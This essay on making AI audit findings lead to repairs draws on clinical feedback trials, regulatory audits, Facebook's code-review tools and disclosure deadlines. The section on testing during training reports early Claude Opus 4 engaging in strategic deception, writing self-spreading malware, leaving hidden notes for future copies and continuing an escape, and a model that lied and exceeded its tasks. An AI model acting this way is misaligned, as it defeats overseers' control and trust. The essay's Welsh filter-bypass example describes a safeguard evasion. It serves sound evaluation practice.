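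Two much larger trials in the UK's National Health Service were also disappointing. Stanworth, Walwyn and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions*, worked with a national audit that checks whether patients' transfusions follow guidelines. One trial covered surgery and the other blood cancers and related diseases, and each involved about 135 hospitals or groups of hospitals.

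The researchers tested two improvements. Some hospitals received redesigned reports with specific recommendations and a summary of at most six pages, compared with about 50 pages for the usual report. Some received an online toolkit for sharing the results with colleagues, setting goals and planning changes, along with a phone call offering help. Some received both, and some received neither.

Neither improvement helped. In the surgical trial, 17.6% of patients in hospitals with redesigned reports received only appropriate transfusions, compared with 18.4% in hospitals with the usual reports. The figure was 18.0% in hospitals with the toolkit and 18.1% in those without it. In the other trial, hospitals with each improvement did slightly worse than those without it, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

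Staff at about one in five hospitals never downloaded their report, although they had spent time collecting the data for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most hospitals did download their reports, and most of those that were offered the toolkit logged in to it at least once. But a hospital could log in once without changing how its surgeons order blood. *How do hospitals respond to feedback about blood transfusion practice?*, a study of four cases from the same field, found that hospitals needed to do more to get feedback to the frontline staff whose decisions it concerned, and that clear roles helped hospitals respond.

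A well-written recommendation isn't enough to get a problem fixed, so an AI evaluator should at least find out, within a week or two, whether the filter team has opened the report. A company can answer that long before it can show a repair.

### The Dutch toolbox of suggested actions

*Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox* (Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues, 2019) reports a more encouraging trial in 21 Dutch intensive-care units. Every unit received an online dashboard showing how well it managed patients' pain, with a blank action plan for recording obstacles, actions, responsible people and deadlines. For 10 randomly chosen units, the researchers filled this plan with a "toolbox", a list of likely obstacles and suggested actions, some with materials to download. Staff could choose from the list, adapt the suggestions or add their own.

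Besides sending a form, the researchers visited each unit at the start and phoned every four to six weeks to ask about progress and check that the plan was up to date.

Over six months, the share of nursing shifts in which a patient's pain management was adequate rose from 59.8% to 74.5% in the units with the toolbox, and from 69.3% to 74.1% in the others. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The toolbox units started lower and ended at about the same level, so they may have improved more partly because they had more room to improve. Roos-Blom and colleagues thought this had little influence, since both groups could still have done much better.

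The improvement was mostly in how often staff measured pain, and patients were no more likely to have acceptable pain scores. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. The safeguards team might start testing its chatbot in Welsh every week and report this as progress, while the chatbot went on writing fraudulent emails.

*Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions* (Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues, 2019) examined what the units had planned. Units without the toolbox had fewer ideas for improvement. Of their 81 planned actions, 28 involved checking the data or exploring possible solutions, compared with 25 of 153 in the toolbox units. Eight of the 11 units without the toolbox planned announcements at staff meetings, while eight of the 10 units with it planned to build or adapt reminders in their electronic records. Reminders take more work to set up but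 don't depend on everyone remembering an announcement.

The toolbox helped units make plans more than it helped them carry them out. Units in both groups typically completed about 60% of their planned actions, and an action took about two months on average. Staff blamed a lack of time, competing projects such as a new records system, and doubts about the data. No unit chose the suggestion to give nurses more authority to prescribe pain medication. That might have reduced pain more directly than another reminder, but the hospital would have had to change what nurses were allowed to do.

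A suggested list of actions could help an AI developer whose engineers don't know how to fix a problem, but someone who can give them time to do the work also needs to approve the plan.

### Why the trials seem to disagree with the Cochrane review

The Cochrane review found larger effects in trials that included action plans, which seems hard to reconcile with Feedback GAP and the transfusion trials. But the review compared different trials, so something other than the plans may explain the larger effects.

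The association also rests on a fairly small part of the evidence. *Trends in behaviour change techniques for implementing and de-implementing healthcare practices* (Duncan, Patey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 261 of the trials collected for the review. In those trials, researchers used action planning for only 14% of the practices they wanted clinicians to adopt or do more often, and 17% of those they wanted to reduce.

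"Action plan" can mean different things. The plans that Cochrane recommends contain specific advice for improvement, whereas the Ontario doctors received a mostly blank form and had to supply the ideas themselves. The Dutch trial compared a blank plan with one full of suggestions, and the suggestions seemed to help. The review found no clear benefit from writing plans jointly with the recipients, which is consistent with this.

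This doesn't explain the transfusion trials, in which hospitals received specific recommendations but didn't improve. Perhaps the recommendations didn't reach the right people, or the association in the review is partly spurious. An action plan can probably help when it contains ideas that the recipients lack and somebody makes sure they use it. An AI evaluator shouldn't expect much from attaching a template to a report.

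### Helping people use the feedback

Facilitation includes making sure that people use a plan, and by 2020 researchers had tested it alongside feedback in 104 randomised trials. It usually meant meeting the clinicians in person to discuss the results, explain the guidelines or decide what to change. The typical programme had about three sessions and, where researchers recorded the time, took about two hours in total. Experts in the medical subject led the sessions in about half of the trials. In others, a colleague or a specialist in improving care led them.

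Facilitation varied so much between trials that it is hard to turn "facilitation works" into instructions. Facilitators chose the priorities in 43 trials and clinicians chose them in 19. In about half of the trials, it isn't clear whether anyone tried to find out why performance was poor before proposing a solution. A facilitator who skips this step may train people who already know what to do but lack the time to do it.

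For the Welsh chatbot, facilitation could begin with a two-hour meeting in which the evaluator and the filter team read 20 of the fraudulent emails the chatbot wrote. They would look for patterns, such as requests that mix Welsh and English, and agree on the first few actions. They could then hold two short calls in February to check whether the work had stalled.

The product manager should attend at least part of the first meeting, because the filter team will probably need a manager's permission to postpone other work. By contrast, about 83% of the facilitation programmes in the clinical trials were for clinicians alone, and none were for managers alone.

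### When every recommendation is accepted

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that make or supply AI software for finding, screening and assessing job candidates. All the companies had agreed to take part. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), some of the software let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some of it guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names.

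The auditors made 296 recommendations and asked each company to respond with actions. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%.

Acceptance does show that someone at each company had read the recommendations, decided not to contest them and proposed a response, which is more than many AI evaluators get. Acceptance also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem or disagreed with the finding.

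But agreeing is easy, especially when the request comes from a regulator that can impose fines. Agreement doesn't show that a company started the work, finished it or solved the problem. Within six months, the Dutch hospital units had completed only about 60% of the actions they had chosen for themselves, so it would be surprising if the recruitment companies completed nearly everything they had accepted.

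Developers can easily complete some recommendations without fixing anything. One company told candidates that it kept their profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it added new information, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. The ICO recommended that the company review its retention periods and stop holding information indefinitely. The company could finish the review quickly without deleting any profiles. To check that it had stopped holding information indefinitely, an auditor would have to search the database and confirm that the company had deleted the profiles that should have expired.

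The ICO followed up only with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks or failings. It examined their evidence and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations", which could mean they had nearly finished or had just begun. The ICO's account of the audits' impact does not include the number of recommendations completed. It reports that companies rated the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping them reduce privacy risks, but a company's opinion of its own regulator is weak evidence that the risks fell.

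The ICO could have made the 97% figure much more informative by also stating how many of the 296 recommendations the companies reported as complete after six months, and how many of those its staff had checked.

### The European duty to reply

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes this kind of response compulsory. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Most of these audits cover duties such as moderating content and explaining advertisements rather than AI models, but an AI regulator could copy the procedure for responding to recommendations.

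If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the auditor has to make operational recommendations, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The company then normally has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" describing what it has done or will do. It can reject a recommendation but has to give its reasons and describe any other steps it is taking to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) provides a template for these replies.

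Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Six more platforms had to be audited in the second round, according to KPMG, a consultancy. The published replies show that companies respond to audits, but give much less evidence of whether the problems go away.

Meta (2024) described five findings from its first audit, two of which it had already dealt with. In February 2024, it addressed the lack of an option for Facebook Dating users to turn off recommendations based on their activity. In April, it added missing explanations of why it had removed certain advertisements. The other three concerned gaps in its transparency report, and Meta said it was still working on them. An outsider could look for these specific changes, although the account is Meta's own.

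Companies also use their right to refuse recommendations. In its reply to its second audit, which the accounting firm EY completed in August 2025, Google explains why it will not implement some recommendations. A refusal with reasons can be more useful than a vague acceptance, because a regulator can judge the reasons.

The social network X gave a less informative answer in its first reply. Under the template, companies should explain how a measure will lead to compliance, unless this is "immediately observable". For one recommendation, X (2024) wrote only, "Compliance is immediately observable." That may have been true, but readers who couldn't observe it themselves learned nothing.

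The auditor may not check the company's reply either. In the next round, the auditor stated in the report published by X (2025) that its examination had not covered the information in X's separate implementation report. This is understandable, since a company writes its reply after seeing the auditor's recommendations, but the auditor gives readers no assurance about the promised fixes until a later audit tests them.

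Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG, report that transparency problems continued in the second round of audits. That round included new platforms, and auditors may have looked at different things, so the continued problems don't establish that companies ignored the first recommendations.

Because the audits are annual, researchers could estimate how many recommendations companies follow by checking each one against the next year's report. If an auditor made 20 recommendations in 2024, retested all 20 problems in 2025 and found eight of them again, the company would have fixed at most 12. If the auditor retested only 10, researchers would not know whether the other 10 had been fixed and should not count them as fixed. These checks would be easy if every audit had to begin with the previous year's recommendations.

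Even requiring AI developers to reply would be an improvement. Written replies would have helped the Belfer Center researchers interpret the many findings for which they found no public fix. Evaluators can ask for written replies in their contracts without waiting for a law.

### Auditing your own advice

Some auditors are reluctant to recommend a specific fix because they may later have to judge whether it worked. Suppose an auditor tells the company to translate every Welsh message into English before filtering it. The company does so, but the chatbot still writes fraudulent emails when people use slang. The auditor now has a reason to overlook the failure, since reporting it means admitting that the advice was bad. The company can also reply that it did what the auditor asked.

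This is a serious objection, and it becomes stronger if the evaluator sells the company help with the repair. The Digital Services Act therefore bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has provided the platform with related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and from providing such services for 12 months after the audit. Yet the same law requires auditors to recommend specific measures when they find a problem, so it treats being paid to carry out a fix, but not recommending one, as a conflict of interest.

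Refusing to give any advice would avoid the conflict, but the Dutch units that received no suggestions ran out of ideas, and a small AI company that has never built a safeguard for Welsh might too.

The evaluator can reduce the conflict by requiring a result and only suggesting ways to reach it. In the rewritten recommendation, the company has to refuse 95% of fraudulent requests, but it can use translation, a new filter or any other method. Following a suggestion doesn't excuse the company if it still fails the test. The evaluator should agree to these terms in writing before the company starts work. Having someone else run the final test removes most of the remaining temptation to be lenient.

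The suggestions could also come from someone other than the evaluator. Several Dutch units wanted to know what the best-performing units did. A public institute could offer AI developers that kind of information by keeping a list of safeguards that have worked at different companies. Developers might refuse to share their best methods with competitors, and some details would help people get around the safeguards. But a company could probably disclose that testing its filter on mixed Welsh and English exposed a weakness without revealing how the filter works.

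## Choosing when and how often to report

Suppose two evaluators test the chatbot in our example. The first tests it every month but takes ten weeks to write each report, so the filter team has usually changed the filter by the time it reads the results. The second tests the chatbot once and reports within two days, but its report arrives just after the company has launched the chatbot in Welsh. Neither evaluator gives the company results when it could most easily use them, although one reports often and the other quickly.

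An auditor therefore has to consider how often to report, how soon after the work people get the results, and whether they get them before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a public launch. The clinical trials mostly provide evidence about how often to report. The closest evidence on speed comes from software engineers at Facebook, and the only evidence on model release decisions comes from a few individual cases.

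### Whether repeating feedback helps

Ivers and colleagues reanalysed the trials from the 2012 Cochrane review and found that more frequent feedback was associated with much larger effects. They also repeated the analysis with only the trials published by 2002. The table shows the estimated gain in percentage points, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| How often recipients got feedback | Trials up to 2010 | Trials up to 2002 |
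|---|---|---|
| Up to weekly | 27.6 (5) | 28.6 (2) |
| Up to monthly | 18.5 (10) | 18.3 (4) |
| Less than monthly | 14.0 (26) | 1.1 (10) |
| Once | 7.5 (52) | 10.0 (30) |

The weekly figure in the first column rests on five comparisons, so the apparent steady dose-response pattern is tentative. In the older trials, feedback repeated less often than monthly did worse than a single report, and the order reversed only as more trials appeared.

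The current Cochrane review, by contrast, found smaller effects when feedback was repeated. Control theory would predict larger effects because, as Ivers and Foy explain, a busy person can easily set aside one report, but a series of reports showing the same gap is harder to ignore, especially if colleagues are improving.

The two analyses may disagree partly because the current review adjusted for co-interventions such as training and the 2014 reanalysis did not. If the programmes that repeated feedback also offered more training, some of the benefit that the 2014 reanalysis attributed to repetition may have come from the training.

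A short calculation shows how the newer result could mislead if researchers repeat feedback mainly on harder problems. Suppose that repetition always adds 2 points to the gain. On easy problems, a single report achieves 10 points and repeated reports achieve 12. On hard problems, they achieve 2 and 4. If 80% of the single-report trials deal with easy problems, but only 20% of the repeated-report trials do, the average gains are:

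single report = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

repeated reports = 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points

Repetition now looks harmful, even though it helped in every trial. Adjusting for baseline performance might not correct this, because two clinics can both start at 50% for different reasons. One clinic's doctors may not have read a new guideline, while the other's patients may be refusing the treatment.

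Repetition may also weaken feedback because recipients tire of it and because a report can arrive before there is enough new information to put in it. *Feasibility of a quality improvement project to increase adherence* describes an emergency department that planned to send doctors monthly feedback on their use of a scan for blood clots in the lungs. Each doctor ordered between zero and six scans a month, so the rate of inappropriate scans would have varied widely by chance, and the project switched to quarterly feedback. For a doctor who orders three scans a month, one more inappropriate scan can raise the rate from 33% to 67%.

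The trials therefore don't show how often an auditor should report. *Best practice guidance for antibiotic audit and feedback interventions in primary care*, which records a consensus among experts, recommends repeating feedback with updated data but says the best frequency is unknown. It seems sensible for an AI auditor to send a new report when there is a new result. The team doesn't need another 20-page report on a filter that hasn't changed since last month, and a one-line reminder is enough for an overdue action.

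### The overnight list at Facebook

Facebook's engineers use a program called Infer to search code for mistakes without running the code, a technique known as static analysis. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of giving engineers the results.

At first, Infer checked all the code of Facebook's Android app once a night and listed the problems. The Infer team read the list and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

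The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues comment on an engineer's change before it joins the main code. Infer added its comments usually within about 15 to 20 minutes. Engineers now fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms hadn't changed.

Chance can't explain such a large gap, even with so few problems on the first list. But the team didn't randomly assign engineers to the two kinds of report, and more than the timing changed. The overnight list covered the whole app, including old mistakes that might never have caused trouble. In code review, Infer normally reported only mistakes that the new change had introduced, and reported them to the person who had just made it. The 70-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of speed, a better choice of recipient and a different set of problems.

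Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. One was that switching between tasks takes effort. An engineer who wrote code this morning remembers what it is supposed to do and which other parts depend on it. To fix code from three months ago, the same engineer has to stop current work, relearn the old code, make the repair and remember where they were. The other was relevance. The person who made an old mistake may have changed teams or left the company, and whoever receives the warning may have no reason to care about it.

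Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports later figures that fit this account. Engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they find it while writing the code and in hours if they find it during review, but a fix can take days once the code is in use. When a task passed through three or more owners, finding the right one took close to half the total time. Some of the extra delay is probably unrelated to memory, since defects that escape earlier checks may be harder to fix.

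A long list can still work if going through it is somebody's job. Facebook's security engineers use another tool, Zoncolan, which produces a list of problems across the whole codebase. They pick out the real dangers and pass them to product teams with advice. In six months this list led to action on 122 severe problems, while Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented 211. Good timing doesn't make a difficult repair easy. When Infer began reporting concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, engineers fixed only about half of them.

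An AI auditor could copy the code-review arrangement for the Welsh filter. Each time an engineer proposed a change to the filter, and before anyone approved it, the company's software would send the filter a set of Welsh requests and show the engineer how many got through. This should work for filters, written instructions to a model and the software around the model, because engineers change all of these in small steps. It is harder to apply to the model itself, because a training run can last for weeks and engineers can rarely trace a bad result to one recent change.

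### Testing a model during training

The nearest equivalent for a model is to test an early version while the developer can still change the training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes how Apollo Research tested an early version of the model for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo doubted these attempts would have worked in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy this version "either internally or externally".

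Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of it to a more general fault: early versions were too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt (text given to a model before a conversation starts to set how it behaves). Some would plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. Anthropic changed the training several times and found it had accidentally left out a relevant dataset. After restoring the dataset and making other changes, it judged the problem "largely mitigated".

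Anthropic already knew about the problem, so Apollo's report may not have caused the fix. The case is more useful as an example of what a developer can do with an early finding. Once a training run has finished, a developer can add a missing dataset only by doing more training.

A second problem in the same model had a worse outcome. When testers told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat because models rarely started such an escape and Anthropic's security should be able to stop one. The worse outcome is consistent with late findings being harder to act on, though the two problems may also have differed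 in difficulty.

### Testing just before release

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's safety standard in September 2026, came much later in a model's development. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

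By this stage OpenAI had paid for most of the training, so earlier tests might have saved it much more. But these tests still came before release, the decision that was hardest to reverse. If OpenAI had found the same faults in November, customers would already have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would have broken those products. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

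One case can't show how often a late finding stops a launch. OpenAI's own staff ran these tests, so its managers could hardly dismiss the results as the work of outsiders who didn't understand the model. Companies may also have launched despite similar results, and those cases would be less likely to reach the news.

An outside evaluator can improve the odds by counting back from the decision:

latest start = decision date − (time to test and report + time to repair + time to retest)

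If the company will decide on 1 March whether to launch, and the evaluation takes two weeks, the repair three weeks and the retest one week, the evaluation has to start by 18 January. The AI Security Institute estimates that its quickest, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests that need substantial human work take one to two weeks to run, and the most thorough ones take several weeks. So an evaluator who gets access ten days before a launch can report little beyond the automated results, and the company won't have time to act on them unless it postpones the launch. The contract should set the date of access as well as the date of the report.

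### Testing after release

A released model keeps changing, so it needs more tests. A calendar is a poor guide to when, because a chatbot may stay the same for two months and then change overnight. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after a significant change, such as a model update, a connection to web search or a new option for customers to fine-tune the model. It also suggests testing after developments outside the company, such as the discovery of a new way round the safeguards. The company may not hear about these promptly, so a test every three months would be useful as well.

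The timing of a report should depend on when the recipient can next act. *Audit and feedback and clinical practice guideline adherence*, a study of US veterans' health facilities, counted monthly feedback as timely because a quarterly report could come too late to affect a patient's next appointment. Monthly or more frequent feedback was clearly the norm in the high-performing facilities, while accounts of its frequency in the low-performing ones conflicted. This doesn't show that timing caused the difference in performance, since a well-run facility probably does many things better. The reasoning still applies to the Welsh filter. If the team updates it every second Monday, a report that arrives the day after an update may needlessly wait 13 days.

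### When the released model is not the one tested

The earlier an evaluator tests a model, the more the model is likely to change before release. Apollo warned about an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic never released, and Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic believed, mainly from similar scenarios in its own automated tests, that the final model behaved about as well as other released models. The public therefore has only the company's assurance about the model it released. A commenter on the forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final tests, though they thought companies that admitted no such risks were far worse.

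Early tests can also miss problems. If a model obeys almost any harmful instruction, this fault will turn up in nearly every test and may hide subtler ones. An evaluator might find those only after the developer fixes the obvious one, which is another reason to test again.

Some early findings stay relevant for longer than others. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between tests of a model without safeguards, which estimate what it is capable of, and tests with safeguards, which measure what an ordinary user can get from it. The paper argues that companies should report both, and found that outside evaluators had mostly tested models with safeguards on. A finding that an early version without safeguards can help someone make a weapon stays relevant even after the developer adds a new filter, because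 users might get round the filter or thieves might steal the model. But if the version is merely too obedient, another month of training could fix it. A report should therefore identify the exact version and state which safeguards were on, so that nobody quotes an old result as if it described the current product.

### Keeping each finding as a test

The best way to keep a finding from going out of date is to save it as a test that someone can run again. For the Welsh chatbot, the annex to the evaluator's recommendation already contains most of what this test needs. The company can automate the test, run it on every new version, including early ones, and learn within hours if the problem has returned. A full re-audit with new requests is still necessary to establish that a fix works.

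Facebook does something similar with a common programming error that crashes its Android apps. Once engineers have removed every instance of the error from a section of code, they mark that section as clean. Facebook's systems then block any change that would bring the error back.

People who have to act on AI audits seem to want this too. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, showed records from audits of AI shopping assistants to four specialists in responsible AI. The specialists found a summary of the failures insufficient and wanted to know how the auditors had produced each one and whether the same attack would still succeed after a fix. Four people is a small sample, but an engineer who has to repair the filter would probably ask for the same things.

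Saved tests would be especially useful when a developer abandons a model. OpenAI could take the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and run them on the first version of its successor, while changing the training would still be fairly easy. Anthropic already repeats some of its work in this way. Its *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) includes an automated behavioural audit like the one it used for Claude Opus 4.

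A saved test becomes less reliable if the model learns from it. Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because the training data included published transcripts of those experiments. Developers should keep saved tests out of the training data, and an outside evaluator should keep some of the requests private. A developer can also contaminate a test indirectly, by adjusting the training until the score improves. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* includes a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training, and an auditor could ask any developer for the same information.

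A large collection of tests will also produce false alarms. Suppose the company has 200 saved tests, and each fails at random 1% of the time when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm on each new version is then 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the results. Facebook's automated warnings became so numerous that important ones could get lost, so it switched off the sources that rarely led to useful action. If the company's system reruns each failed test with new requests and raises an alarm only after a second failure, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 2%. A repeated failure on one of the most serious tests should block a release, while other repeated failures can go to the team that owns the component, ideally before its next update.

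## Deciding what to publish and what happens if nothing is done

Suppose 1 March passes and the chatbot in our example still refuses only 55 of 100 fraudulent requests in Welsh. The company received the finding and agreed to a plan, but it has neither repaired the filter nor switched off the feature. The evaluator could publish the result, take it to a regulator or try to enforce the contract. Any of these is more likely to lead to a repair if the company knew about it from the start, because the company can't act before the deadline to avoid a consequence it doesn't know about.

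### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its program as Face++. Some widely used collections of test photographs were less than a quarter female and had very few darker-skinned faces, so the researchers built their own from pictures of members of parliament. Their collection was 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned. All three programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

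On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the Gender Shades paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the study at a conference on 24 February. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

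*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
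| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5 |

It is tempting to treat Amazon and Kairos as a control group and conclude that public naming closed the gaps. But a controlled comparison needs two measurements of every company:

effect of naming = change at the named companies − change at the others

Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the change in their gaps is unknown. IBM's gap shrank by 17.7 points. Amazon's gap would have shrunk just as much, without anyone naming the company, if it had been 49.1 points in 2017, and not at all if it had been 31.4.

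The two groups also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its technology to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore been exposed to some of the publicity, which could make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The improvements were also largest where the audit had found the worst results. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. However, the programs already made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that their error rates could not have fallen much.

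It is harder to tell whether the private notice or the publicity did more. IBM's new version came two weeks after the newspaper article, so the company had probably started work before then. Microsoft and Face++ released theirs more than four months after the article. All three companies knew from the start that the results would become public, so the study can't show what a purely private report would have achieved. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors together added to the pressure, since none would want to be the only one left with the problem. That is plausible, but three companies are too few to test it.

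The case also shows why an auditor should be careful about publishing a company's own account of its repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women after its update, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results in which its program was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard cases. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought the error rate for these women was about a fifth of what the audit found.

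### Disclosure with a deadline

Computer-security researchers have much more experience deciding when to publish a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes them on a fixed timetable. Its members had previously spent more than a decade letting each software company decide when the public should learn of a flaw. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took over six months, and companies never fixed some flaws.

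Project Zero now sends a company a detailed technical report on a flaw in its software and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway, though the company can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a fix in that time. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

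If a company refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the company's response. The team believes this has made companies examine its reports more carefully before rejecting them. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it announces each report within a week of making it, giving the date the deadline expires but no technical details.

By 29 July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero published them. Since the 14-day extension became available in February 2015, they had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, or 96.9% in total. These percentages exclude flaws that companies refused to fix, which Project Zero labels separately. Schoen (2022) included them and found that companies had fixed 93.4% of 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021 and refused to fix 3.7%, while the rest were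 still unfixed.

The average time to fix also fell, from about 80 days to 52 over the three years to 2021. But Schoen warns that Project Zero's researchers choose what to study, so a change in their targets could explain part of the fall.

In February 2015, Google (2015) reported an earlier figure. Companies had met the 90-day deadline for 95% of the 73 flaws that the team had filed and companies had fixed since 1 October 2014. This is less convincing than it looks, because the sample covered only four and a half months and so could not have included a flaw that took five months to fix.

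Nobody randomly assigned deadlines to some flaws and not others, so these figures can't show exactly how much the deadline achieved. The comparison with the team's earlier experience is still fairly persuasive, especially as one company responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies deal with its reports before others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower responses to other researchers. An AI evaluator less well known than a team at Google should probably expect a slower response.

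A deadline can also encourage a hasty repair. Until 2020, Project Zero could publish a flaw as soon as the company fixed it. The team then began a trial of waiting the full 90 days even if the fix came early, partly to encourage more thorough fixes (Willis, 2020). If a fix proved incomplete, the team added this to the original report and did not grant a new deadline. An AI evaluator could use the same rule. If the company blocks only the 100 Welsh requests in the report, it shouldn't get another three months to block the rest.

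### Adapting the deadline to AI

Several researchers have proposed similar rules for AI. Raji and Buolamwini describe the way Gender Shades was disclosed, first privately and then publicly, as a model for "coordinated bias disclosure". In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and better ways to send a report to every developer it affects. An AI flaw may affect several developers because a trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on others, whereas security researchers can usually report a flaw to the one company that wrote the faulty code.

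A single 90-day rule would not suit every AI flaw, since a fault in the model itself might have to wait for the next training run. The evaluator could then allow more time for the repair but set an early deadline for restricting the affected feature. Delivering the fix is often easier than in ordinary software, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. By comparison, Schoen found that developers of WebKit, which Apple's Safari browser uses, took an average of 12 days to write a fix and another 61 to release it to users. If a company has published a model's weights, however, it can't make users install an update.

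The harder problem is that some AI findings are dangerous to publish, because anyone can use them by pasting a sentence into a chatbot. In our example, even the word "Welsh" would tell a fraudster how to get past the filter. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because its reports usually cover only one part of an attack and turning them into a working one takes considerable skill. That argument doesn't apply to findings that work as soon as they are pasted.

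The evaluator therefore has to decide when to publish each part of the finding. At the deadline, it could announce that the chatbot failed in one of the 20 languages tested, that it wrote 45 of the 100 fraudulent emails it was asked for, and that the company missed the agreed repair date. It could name the language once the company has fixed the filter or switched off the feature, and keep the requests private for future tests. This gives customers a reason to ask questions without giving fraudsters instructions. The drawback is that honest Welsh-speaking customers get less information than they might want. If a model helps with a dangerous weapon, the evaluator should send the method only to the developer and the relevant authorities, and may have to leave it out of the public version permanently.

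### What publicity does in hospitals and workplaces

Publication could influence a company by driving away its customers, or by making its managers fear that it will. Evidence from health care gives little reason to count on customers leaving. *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers* (Metcalfe and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review of 12 studies, found that publishing performance data may make little or no difference to which providers patients use, though it may slightly improve some patient outcomes. The reviewers had low confidence in all these results and judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy.

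Patients often have little choice of hospital, and few read statistical reports. Most chatbot users are unlikely to read an audit either. A bank that wants to put the chatbot on its website has more reason to read one, because it may have to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. An evaluator who wants to influence an AI company through its customers should therefore write for the people who buy AI systems for businesses.

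*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found a much larger effect in American workplaces. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release. Johnson used this cut-off to estimate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

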